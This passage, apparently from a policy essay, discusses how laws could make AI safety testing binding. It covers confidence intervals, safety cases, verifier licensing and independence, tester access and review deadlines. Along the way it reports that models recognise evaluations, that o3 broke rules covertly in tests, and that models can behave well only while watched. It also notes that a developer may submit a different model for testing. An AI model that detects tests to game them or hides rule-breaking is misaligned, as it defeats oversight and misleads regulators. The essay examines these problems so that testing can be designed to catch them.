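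Much AI testing doesn't follow basic statistical practice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models. Without a margin of error on benchmark results, a regulator can't tell whether a small improvement in safety is real.

### When the results are unclear

Suppose the Heron experiment had produced a less clear result than in the earlier example. Of 60 novices who used Heron and a search engine, 12 (20%) wrote a workable plan, compared with seven of the 60 (about 12%) who had only the search engine. Heron seems to have raised the success rate by about eight percentage points, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about 21.

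If the law sets the limit at a ten-point rise, the outcome depends on who has to prove what, and how firmly.

| Certainty required | Developer must prove the rise is below ten points | Regulator must prove the rise is above ten points |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Release | Release |
| 95% | Block | Release |

On these results alone, there is about a 60% chance that the true rise is below ten points. The company would therefore win under the looser standard, whoever has the burden of proof. If the law requires 95% certainty, neither side can prove its case, so whoever has the burden loses. Debating who should carry the burden is therefore of little use until the law also sets the standard of proof.

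The burden of proof also determines who pays for a better experiment. If Heron really raised success by five points, its maker would need about 600 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of proving that the rise was below ten points. Large trials take time, and Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* notes that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release.

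Real experiments can be just as ambiguous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for rebuilding a virus from its genetic code. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, against 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times. A company arguing that its model is safe and a regulator arguing that it may be dangerous could both cite this trial. The models tested were also well behind those of late 2026.

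At a hearing on an emergency order under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have the burden of proof but would need to show only that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase. In federal contracting, where the same phrase is the standard for suspending a company, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If a court read it the same way here, Heron's unclear results might be enough to keep it off the market.

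Representative Celeste Maloy, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, wants to put more of the burden on developers. In a statement from Representative Sara Jacobs's office, Maloy said they should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their models are widely used. A law could require this without making developers prove that a model is safe. The developer would have to prove that it ran the required tests properly and reported every result, and the regulator would then have to prove that the model was too dangerous. A company that had run only a tiny experiment would fail the first step, so it couldn't benefit from its own poor evidence.

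That division works for a model that stays on the company's servers, where officials can correct a mistake. Before a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, it should have to prove both points. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in a bill analysis by California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), warned that waiting for stronger evidence could "make mitigation impossible", and publishing weights is the clearest example of that risk. Some harmless models would stay unpublished under this rule.

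### What a clean test proves

One successful demonstration can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, if other testers can repeat it. Failed attempts to demonstrate the ability are much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the testers may have prompted the model poorly or given up too early.

When testers try to get around a safeguard and never succeed, statistics can at least limit how often it fails. If the safeguard fails in a proportion *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is:

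(1 − *p*)^*n*

When testing finds no failures, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the rate that would give a 5% chance of finding none. For 300 attempts, it is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a close approximation. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000, testers therefore need about 30,000 attempts without a failure, or about 47,000 if there is one failure.

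If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. So 300 failed attempts by testers don't rule out that a safeguard is this weak.

Software can run 30,000 attempts cheaply, but the attempts have to be independent. If testers write 300 questions and have a program reword each one 100 times, they may learn little more than they would from the original 300. The grading also has to be reliable. An automated grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 would produce about 30 false alarms for experts to check. A grader that misses dangerous answers is worse, because the model then appears safer than it is.

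### Why real use differs from the test

The calculation applies only to attempts like those in the test. Attackers will choose methods that the testers didn't think of and share the ones that work. They may connect the model to new tools or spread a request over a long conversation. The company may also update the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to protect construct validity, which means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and ecological validity, which means that its conditions resemble real use. A multiple-choice test on viruses might have little of either if the danger is that a model can guide someone through laboratory work.

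Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92.

A model's ability to recognize tests can distort the results. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that training OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly cut its rate of covert rule-breaking from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the trained model also recognized tests more often, and the researchers found that this recognition itself reduced the bad behavior. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.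 More trials can't fix this, because even 30,000 would only measure how the model behaves when it thinks someone is checking.

OpenAI has proposed some of what a legal test might contain. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress in September for common testing and independent assessment. He also wanted developers to monitor models for misaligned behavior, in which a model pursues its goal against its users' intent, and to "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place". That wording puts at least some of the burden of proof on developers.

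Stanciuc reported that OpenAI also wanted the law to require models to pass an alignment evaluation before deployment. Lehane's essay describes such a requirement only as a step that OpenAI had introduced for its own Astra model, before wider use inside the company. Making it law would still be good, given the test escapes of 2026. But Lehane gives no pass mark, and a model that recognizes the evaluation may pass by behaving well only while it is being tested.

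OpenAI's monitoring of Astra may produce better evidence, because records of ordinary work inside the company are less artificial than test results. The company says it monitors everything the model does, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. A regulator could require several weeks of such monitored internal use before public release, with limits on what the model can access during that time. But a few weeks of use by employees would reveal little about rare failures.

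### A safety case as the legal filing

No single test can show whether a model is safe enough, so a law could require the developer to file a safety case that brings the evidence together. Britain adopted this method for offshore oil platforms in the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. An operator must explain how it has controlled the main dangers, and can't run the platform until the regulator accepts the explanation.

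If Heron's maker claimed that the public version gives novices no substantial help with listed pathogens, the company would have to support each part of that claim.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | What the regulator should check |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier blocks dangerous requests | Thousands of attempts to get around it | Whether the attempts were independent, used current methods and targeted the version due for release |
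| The company stops people who keep trying | Records of test accounts that it banned | Whether a banned user can open another account |
| Thieves can't obtain the weights | A security audit | Whether the auditors tried to steal them |

Reviewers need to check the parts of a safety case together. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of misuse attempts and the company bans an account after five attempts. Someone with one account has about a 5% chance of success, while someone with 50 accounts has about a 92% chance. Heron's safety case would then depend mainly on how hard it is to open more accounts, and a reviewer who looked only at the classifier would miss this.

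The regulator should also demand a list of every relevant test the company ran, including the ones it abandoned. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. They propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. No auditor could therefore currently satisfy a law that required certainty that a company had hidden nothing.

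A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI regulator could guard against this by having someone outside the company write the strongest argument that the model is dangerous and requiring the company to answer it.

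### Keeping the standard while changing the tests

Test methods change too quickly for Congress to write them into a statute. Hyperdimensional predicted that a safety standard published by the administration "tomorrow" might be irrelevant by September. But the acceptable level of risk is a political choice, and shouldn't change each time someone invents a better benchmark. Congress could specify in the statute which harms are covered, how much risk is acceptable and how much certainty is required, and let the regulator choose the test methods through rules that it must revisit regularly. Under the SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the government would set the safety standards themselves, which would be more flexible but would leave more of the political choice to officials.

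The July FRONTIER Act contains some useful provisions for keeping methods current. The regulator would review its minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year. Each verifier would have to explain how its benchmarks would keep up with the technology, and would lose its license if its methods became obsolete. Verifiers would also have seven days to report new information that undermined an earlier finding.

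The bill does not require the Secretary to publish methods for judging catastrophic risk. If the Secretary has published them, any final emergency order must include a technical assessment that applies them, so a Secretary could avoid this constraint by not publishing any. Congress should set a deadline for publishing the first version. It should also require the Secretary to judge each developer by the methods in force when it submitted its model, unless a newly discovered danger makes the old tests inadequate. The Secretary could publish the methods and still keep the test questions secret.

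## Who runs the tests and how company secrets are protected

Whoever tests a frontier model will see information that its developer wants to keep from competitors and that the government wants to keep from terrorists. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators do the testing inside the companies. The FRONTIER and MONITOR acts would assign much of the testing to licensed independent verification organizations.

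### Government and private testers

The government's clearest advantage is in testing models for weapons risks. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone produces it, even at a private company. A tester without a security clearance couldn't reliably grade a model's answers on the subject and might break the law by keeping them. Government testers could also use intelligence about what real attackers are trying to do. CAISI can't easily do this yet because, as Khan points out, the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements don't exist in usable form.

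Private groups may know more about how models behave. Apollo Research, for example, specializes in testing for deception. When Senator Cantwell published her principles for AI regulation in October, a Democratic committee aide suggested dividing the work, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The aide said that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while third parties might be suited to testing whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape.

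Neither government nor private testers are fully independent. Government testers work for an administration that may want a model released or may dislike the company that made it. Private testers hope the developer will hire them again, and they need a license from an official whom the administration appoints.

Cost is a poor reason to choose weak testing. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic audit of a frontier system costs $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one $1 million or more, and continuous access several million dollars a year. These sums are small for companies that spend billions but large for CAISI. Twenty audits at $1 million each would use up the $20 million a year that the House science committee's bill would authorize for the whole center.

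Khan questions whether Congress needs private verifiers. The federal program for checking the security of cloud services uses private assessors because there are too many services for officials to check. She argues that with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be ready sooner and be harder for the industry to capture. She accepts that a mix of government and private testers would be reasonable as the number of models grows.

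Government staff and licensed verifiers should probably share the testing from the start, with government staff testing for weapons risks and verifiers doing much of the rest. Officials should make the final decision on a release, partly because the Constitution limits how much regulatory power Congress can give to private bodies.

### How verifiers would get and lose their licenses

The July FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed licensing rules. An organization would apply to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security and describe its test methods, its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors. The under secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

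A verifier would lose its license if its plan was misleading, if departing from the plan seriously impaired its work, or if it lost its independence. It would also lose the license if a model it had verified proved too dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to report problems in writing.

Fathom, an organization that advocates independent verification, wants competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". But catastrophes are rare, so bad verification may not lead to a visible accident for years. If the models a careless verifier checked had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the verifier would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. The regulator therefore has to check the verifiers' work before anything goes wrong. FRONTIER would let the under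 secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, but wouldn't require one.

The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct, and could sue only over death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organizations could afford to enter the business. But under the bill, a verifier who was merely careless would owe the victims nothing. Capping damages and requiring insurance up to the cap would keep some financial pressure on verifiers.

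### Why it matters who pays

FRONTIER would require each very large developer to choose and hire a licensed verifier. It leaves most of the rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest to the under secretary. For the separate yearly audit of large developers, it bans payments that depend on the result, as Anthropic's draft bill does.

Such a ban isn't enough, because a verifier that gives the imaginary model Heron a bad report still gets paid this year, but Heron's maker may hire someone else next year. If the verifier has only five clients that pay equal fees, it loses a fifth of its income. Brundage and colleagues note that auditing rules elsewhere often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. With so few frontier developers, many verifiers would have clients above that threshold.

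Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported false readings just below the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a trial of 473 factories. They randomly assigned auditors to about half of the factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment rule achieved alone. Measuring smoke is also easier than measuring the risk from an AI model. But the evidence for this arrangement is much better than the evidence for letting companies choose their own auditors.

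Congress could copy the arrangement by charging developers a levy and having the regulator assign verifiers. A company that just reaches FRONTIER's top tier spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI. A levy of 0.1% of that spending would raise $3.3 million, enough for about three of the deeper audits. Random assignment could assign a biology specialist to cybersecurity work, so the regulator should draw from a list of qualified organizations. It should also change the verifier every few years.

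Auditing firms and the people who work for them both need to be independent. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would audit, and excluding them all might leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company and that other team members disclose theirs. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditing firms and developers. Under FRONTIER, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent.

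### What Boeing's employees checked for the FAA

American aircraft certification goes further than private verification, because the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. The FAA authorizes a unit inside the company to examine designs and test results on the agency's behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, and they reported directly to it, but from 2009 Boeing's managers chose them and they reported to the company.

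Delegation has advantages. The manufacturer's employees know the aircraft, and the FAA can concentrate on new or critical features. But the agency depends on the manufacturer to tell it which features are critical.

On the 737 MAX, new software called MCAS could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing gave it little power at first, then made it much stronger, but key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. A single faulty sensor could trigger it, and faulty readings did so before both crashes.

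The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation found that Boeing had withheld important information and that the FAA's oversight was grossly inadequate. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated unexpectedly, a delay he considered catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the result, and none reported it to the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

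Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people Boeing chooses for the unit and assign them FAA advisers they can contact directly. Managers who interfere with their work face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can take over flight functions without a pilot's command, and the FAA can't delegate checks on critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react.

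The reforms helped but didn't remove the conflict. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing's reorganized unit left fewer opportunities for retaliation, but still some.

A licensed AI verifier would be more independent than a Boeing employee, but it could miss the same kind of change. If Heron's maker weakens a classifier after the first review without saying so, even an honest verifier may approve the wrong product. A testing law should therefore require developers to report any change that affects a known danger, and protect engineers who report it when their managers don't. It should also reserve the first review of any new kind of dangerous ability for government staff.

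### The access a binding test needs

Different questions require different kinds of access. The table draws on the forms of access that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

| Question | What testers need |
|---|---|
| How dangerous could the model be? | A version without safeguards, and permission to retrain it |
| Do the safeguards work? | The version due for release, used through ordinary customer accounts |
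| Did the company leave out bad results? | Test logs, incident reports, meeting notes and interviews with staff |
| Would the weights be safe to publish? | The weights, or a way to retrain the model on the company's machines |
| Has the company trained a model it hasn't mentioned? | Records of how it used its computing power |

Testers need ordinary accounts because a special testing account may bypass the system that bans suspicious customers. They should also work where the company can't watch, because its engineers could otherwise learn the test questions and train the next model to answer them. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried secure hardware that protects both the model and the tests, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

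Under the July bill, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, a verifier could demand records, staff, systems and anything else "reasonably necessary" for its assessment. A developer that refused would face daily fines and possibly a court order. The bill doesn't mention model versions without safeguards, so a developer could argue that a verifier needs access only to the product the developer plans to sell. Congress should name those versions in the law. It should also give government testers their own right of access, because FRONTIER gives officials the verifier's report and supporting materials but no general right to run tests themselves.

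A statute could enforce that right with orders to produce documents and answer questions under oath, within the constitutional limits on inspections. For a release gate, though, the most effective penalty is delaying the release. As in merger review, the waiting period could start only when the developer has supplied everything on a published list. To prevent officials from abusing this rule, the law could give them five working days to identify anything missing and treat the file as complete if they don't.

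### Refusals and substituted models

Some refusals are reasonable. A company may not be able to share customers' private conversations, and export rules may bar foreign testers from seeing certain technology. An independent official should settle such disputes within days. If the company still refuses without a good reason, testers should assume that the missing evidence is unfavorable, which lawyers call an adverse inference. For example, if Heron's maker withholds the version without safeguards, the regulator could assume that this version helps novices make pathogens and set conditions accordingly.

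A developer might also submit a different model for testing from the one it releases. In April 2025 Meta entered a popular public ranking with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that had extra tuning for conversation, and it came second. When the ranking's operators added the version that people could download, it came 32nd. No law governed the ranking, but a company could do the same with a safety test.

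Testers can identify a model file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one weight changes. Anyone can check the hash of published weights, but if the model stays on the company's servers, inspectors have to check the file there. The hash doesn't cover the classifiers, instructions and tools around the model, so the regulator should buy ordinary accounts after the launch and repeat some of the tests.

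Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows why such checks are useful. Software in its diesel cars detected official tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road, but Volkswagen offered other explanations for more than a year. It confessed in 2015, after regulators threatened not to certify its 2016 models.

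Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is already a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. A testing law should add that a clearance covers only the version tested, so that releasing a different version counts as releasing a model without review. A good-faith last-minute fix would need only the quick automated screen for updates. FRONTIER's emergency orders also cover models made by retraining the one named in the order, unless the order provides otherwise, so a company couldn't escape an order by slightly retraining and renaming its model.

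### How existing law treats company secrets

Suppose Heron's maker gives CAISI its safety case and a description of its classifier. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses them without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. That law generally doesn't cover a private verifier's employees. Other laws punish people who steal trade secrets, but a testing statute should impose the same duty of secrecy on everyone who handles these documents.

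Next, a journalist asks for the file under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal public-records law. The agency normally tells the company and lets it object to the file's release. FOIA's fourth exemption protects confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else.

For decades, many courts let agencies withhold a company's mandatory submissions only if releasing them would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to obtain in the future. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each store received from food stamps. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner "customarily and actually" keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not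 decide whether the promise is always necessary.

Heron's maker could easily meet that standard, because it would no longer have to show that a rival could profit from the file. But the exemption doesn't normally cover results that CAISI's own staff produce, because the government didn't obtain them from anyone. The exemption can still protect details in those results that would reveal the company's secrets. Agencies must release any part of a document that they can reasonably separate from the protected parts. FRONTIER would exempt verifiers' reports and supporting materials from FOIA altogether, so a journalist couldn't use it to obtain even the harmless pages.

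If Congress later let the public see more of what companies submit, the government might have to compensate them. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned health and safety data about pesticides that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency. From 1972 to 1978, the law let companies mark such data as trade secrets and guaranteed their confidentiality. Congress then allowed the agency to publish the data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets could be property, and that disclosing data submitted under the guarantee could be a taking, for which the Constitution requires compensation. But Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the 1978 change, because it knew the new terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell its products.

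Before the first developer files anything, an AI law should therefore state what the government may publish, and it should avoid promising secrecy for the whole file. A company could still argue that selling software is an ordinary right, and that the government can't demand its secrets in return for permission to sell. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from raisin growers in 2015, but distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A model that can help someone make a pathogen seems more like a dangerous pesticide than like raisins.

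### Security for testers and dangerous findings

A legal duty of secrecy won't stop spies from stealing company secrets. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel agency. A government store of every developer's weights would be an even better target. So testers should normally leave the weights on the company's machines and work there, using devices that the regulator controls and the company can't monitor.

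FRONTIER would let developers impose security rules on outside testers. Developers could bar yearly auditors from taking notes or removing documents, but their rules for licensed verifiers would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect business secrets. A testing law should apply that standard to auditors too, since an auditor who can't keep notes will struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes.

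Other agencies will want the files. The Pentagon buys AI models and has blacklisted one of their developers, while intelligence agencies may want a model's best hacking methods for themselves. The law should allow an agency to receive a file only for safety testing or to investigate a specific crime, require a record of everyone who opens it, and bar its use in purchasing decisions. FRONTIER is unclear about whether participating state attorneys general would receive unredacted assessment reports. One clause would send them a redacted report, while another would let them receive the reports without mentioning redaction.

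Testers also need rules for handling what they discover. If Heron finds an unknown flaw in hospital software, the testers should promptly tell the software's maker, then warn users after a set deadline. Officials who want to keep the flaw for espionage shouldn't be the only ones deciding whether to disclose it. If the testers find a jailbreak, they should tell Heron's maker first, then other developers whose models have the same weakness. If they obtain working instructions for a pathogen, they should keep them on an isolated system, limit who can read them, and destroy copies they no longer need as evidence.

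### What the public should learn

A mistake by the regulator could also harm people who never use Heron, so they have a strong claim to know why it allowed the release. They can judge that decision without seeing the pathogen instructions or the classifier's design. The regulator could divide the record into three parts.

| Part | Who can read it | What it would contain for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Everyone | The decision and its conditions, the dangers tested, the main results with margins of error, who tested the model and who paid them, and any dispute with the company |
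| Confidential file | The regulator, the company, courts and congressional committees | Full results, the safety case, the classifier's design and interview notes |
| Classified annex | People with clearance who need it, including some company staff | Weapons tasks and the model's answers, and intelligence about attackers |

Some of the company's staff need security clearances so that officials can tell them about classified faults, which the company couldn't otherwise fix. Officials should also have to justify classifying a result, since they could use the annex to hide an embarrassing mistake.

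FRONTIER contains parts of this arrangement. It would allow a confidential annex, and a very large developer would have 30 days after receiving an assessment to publish a summary and a redacted copy. But the company would publish its own account of the findings, and drug companies have often left out bad news when doing the same. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 of the agency's refusal letters with the companies' press releases. The companies issued no release for 11 of the letters and mentioned only about 14% of the agency's points across all 61. The regulator should write the summary for an AI model and let the company attach a reply.

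Under FRONTIER, federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the under secretary to review a redaction, but journalists and researchers couldn't. The bill also doesn't state what happens if the under secretary finds that a company removed too much. Congress should let anyone request a review and require the company to restore any text that the under secretary finds it shouldn't have removed.

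An outsider who has read the full version can also judge whether the redactions are reasonable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted safety document from Anthropic and could then say publicly whether its redactions were reasonable. Each redaction should have an expiration date. Pathogen instructions may need to stay secret permanently, but a description of a jailbreak that no longer works on any model could become public within a year.

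## Deadlines, staffing and what happens when time runs out

Testers with full access to a model can still run out of time. If the agency is small and developers release models often, the default rule for unfinished reviews may determine the outcome of more releases than test results do.

### The parts of a statutory clock

A deadline like the 45 days in Senator Warner's bill has little effect unless the law specifies when it starts. If it starts when the developer gives notice, half the period may pass before testers receive a finished model. If it starts when officials accept the file as complete, they can delay a release by finding something else missing. The published list and five-day check suggested earlier would limit both problems.

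Incomplete files also cause delays later in a review. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews new chemicals before companies may make them. According to the Government Accountability Office's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), when companies sent missing information late, EPA commonly had to redo its risk assessments, sometimes several times for one chemical, which added months.

An AI developer may also change its model during testing, for example by adding a stronger classifier on day 40 of a 45-day review. Restarting the clock would punish the company for fixing something, but without extra time the testers couldn't check the fix. In drug review, a major late amendment can give the FDA up to three more months. An AI law could add ten days and limit the extra testing to whatever the change affects.

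The easiest way to abuse a review deadline is to pause it. A chemical company can voluntarily suspend EPA's 90-day review period, and in almost every review that ran late, the company had done so. EPA officials told GAO that they therefore didn't think the agency had missed its deadlines. But a company has little choice about suspending the review if the alternative is an unfavorable decision.

EPA can also formally extend a review by up to 90 days in total, but it must show good cause and publish its reasons, and a court can review the extension. Between 2016 and early 2023, EPA used this power only once, in response to a partial government shutdown. Officials could get a pause privately instead of justifying an extension in public, so an AI law should set a single cap on the combined length of pauses and extensions.

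The law also has to cover government shutdowns. The one that began in October 2025 lasted 43 days, nearly as long as Warner's 45-day deadline. If the 45 days had continued to run during the shutdown and a missed deadline had counted as approval, a developer could have launched a model that officials had hardly begun to test.

### Whether silence means yes or no

Suppose a regulator can finish 60 reviews a year and developers submit 100 models.

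If a model is approved automatically when the regulator misses its deadline, 40 models go on sale without a finished review. Sensible officials would skip the ones that looked safest, so the harm might be small. But developers would gain from an understaffed regulator, and they could make the shortage worse by submitting several models at once or sending thousands of pages just before a holiday.

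If a model cannot be released without approval even after the deadline passes, every model on sale has had a full review, but 40 others are still waiting at the end of the first year. A company that applies then will wait eight months, and the next year's applicants will wait longer. Officials also have less reason to hurry, because nothing changes when they miss a deadline.

OpenAI's blueprint would automatically permit a model's release if CAISI did not respond by the deadline. Khan criticizes the plan for depending on CAISI's capacity, and suggests either funding the agency to match its workload or replacing the automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

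Both rules leave room for political pressure, particularly while CAISI's staff report informally to a White House office. Just by making sure that the staff do nothing, a White House could get a model released if silence means yes, or punish a company if silence means no. The signed statement suggested earlier for reviews that end in silence would at least make someone responsible for the result.

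Requiring a positive decision should also give companies a reason to lobby for a bigger agency, because they can't sell a product until the agency acts. Chemical makers face such a requirement, but EPA's funding for chemical review stayed roughly level for six years after Congress increased the work.

### Chemical review before and after 2016

Until June 2016, a company could begin producing a new chemical 90 days after notifying EPA, unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. EPA made formal determinations on only about 20% of submissions, so most could proceed without one. Congress then required EPA to make a finding on every new chemical, and impose any necessary restrictions, before production can start. The review period is still 90 days.

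GAO measured how long the completed reviews took under the new rule.

| Year EPA finished the review | 90 days or less | 91 to 180 days | More than 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | 40% | 53% |
| 2018 | 3% | 8% | 89% |
| 2019 | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| 2020 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| 2021 | 6% | 24% | 71% |
| January to mid-May 2022 | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The figure for the second half of 2016 was 66% within 90 days, but GAO started counting that June, so long reviews had little time to show up in the data. The audit has no comparable data from before the change, so it can't show exactly how much slower reviews became. But most companies had previously been free to start after 90 days, and from 2018 most of those whose reviews finished had waited more than 180 days.

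The slower system did produce more decisions. From June 2016 to May 2022, EPA completed 1,201 of these reviews. It restricted 655 of the chemicals, or 55%, and kept another 13 off the market until the companies supplied more information. It banned none, but companies withdrew several hundred notices during review, some perhaps because they expected a refusal. EPA probably caught problems it would once have let through, but overworked reviewers may also impose restrictions to be safe.

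The delays also had a safety downside. Manufacturers said that slow reviews could protect existing chemicals from competition by potentially safer new ones, according to GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed*. The same could happen with AI, since customers waiting for a new model will keep using an old one that may have weaker safeguards.

The requirement for a positive finding doesn't fully explain the delays, because EPA applied the same requirement to new microbes made for commercial use with much less delay. From 2017 to 2021 it finished between 73% and 97% of those reviews within 90 days. But it never had to complete more than 40 in a year, and it restricted only one microbe in that period. A rule that bars a product until the agency approves it need not cause long delays if the agency has few cases and most of them are easy.

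EPA blamed a lack of staff for delays in reviewing ordinary chemicals. The office responsible had the equivalent of 305 full-time employees in fiscal 2022 and estimated that it needed 374. That June, the division reviewing new chemicals had two human health risk specialists, whose work was critical to finishing a review. Senior staff had to train new hires at length while trying to clear the backlog. Management was also at fault, and in January 2025 GAO was still urging the program to adopt a systematic process to improve its performance.

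### Fees and deadlines in drug review

The FDA also doesn't approve a drug by default when it misses a deadline, but since 1992 it has had a financial reason to decide on time. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug companies pay fees that fund the agency's reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs and 12 months for others, and Congress cut the longer deadline to ten months in 1997. The agency could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed too many deadlines.

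Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA can meet a deadline by sending an application back for more work, which is partly why the average stayed above the deadlines. The fees were also paying for more reviewers during this period, so the fall does not show the effect of deadlines alone.

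Review deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still awaiting approval was about eight times as likely to get it in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, that likelihood had fallen nearly twelvefold. This pattern did not appear before 1992.

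It is harder to show whether the rush made drugs less safe. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two other researchers reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted market withdrawals and "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the FDA said it couldn't reproduce the numbers, and one of its officials said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

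Carpenter admitted that the study had left out four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed some too. He also released his data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that, in his corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe problems, compared with 5% of the other 226. Drugs approved near a deadline were therefore three times as likely to have severe problems, down from nearly five times in the original study. These rates are based on about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a handful could change the result again.

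The 2012 study controlled for each drug's disease, novelty and priority status, and for its maker's experience. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Withdrawals are rare, however, and the published standard error implies a plausible range of about 1.5 to 32 for the second figure.

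The rush may have caused the problems. FDA staff told government inspectors that they hurried to finish drug labels at the end of a review, and drugs with deadlines were less likely to go before the agency's outside advisers. But the drugs approved at the last minute may also have had the hardest safety questions. Carpenter and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by matching similar drugs, though matching can't account for differences nobody recorded. They also accept that the benefits of faster access to medicines may have outweighed the safety problems.

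This evidence is good enough to guide how deadlines for AI reviews are designed. A reviewer who still has an unanswered question on the last day should have some option besides rushed approval. Congress also shouldn't make the agency's income depend on how often it finishes on time.

### How many reviews would be open at once

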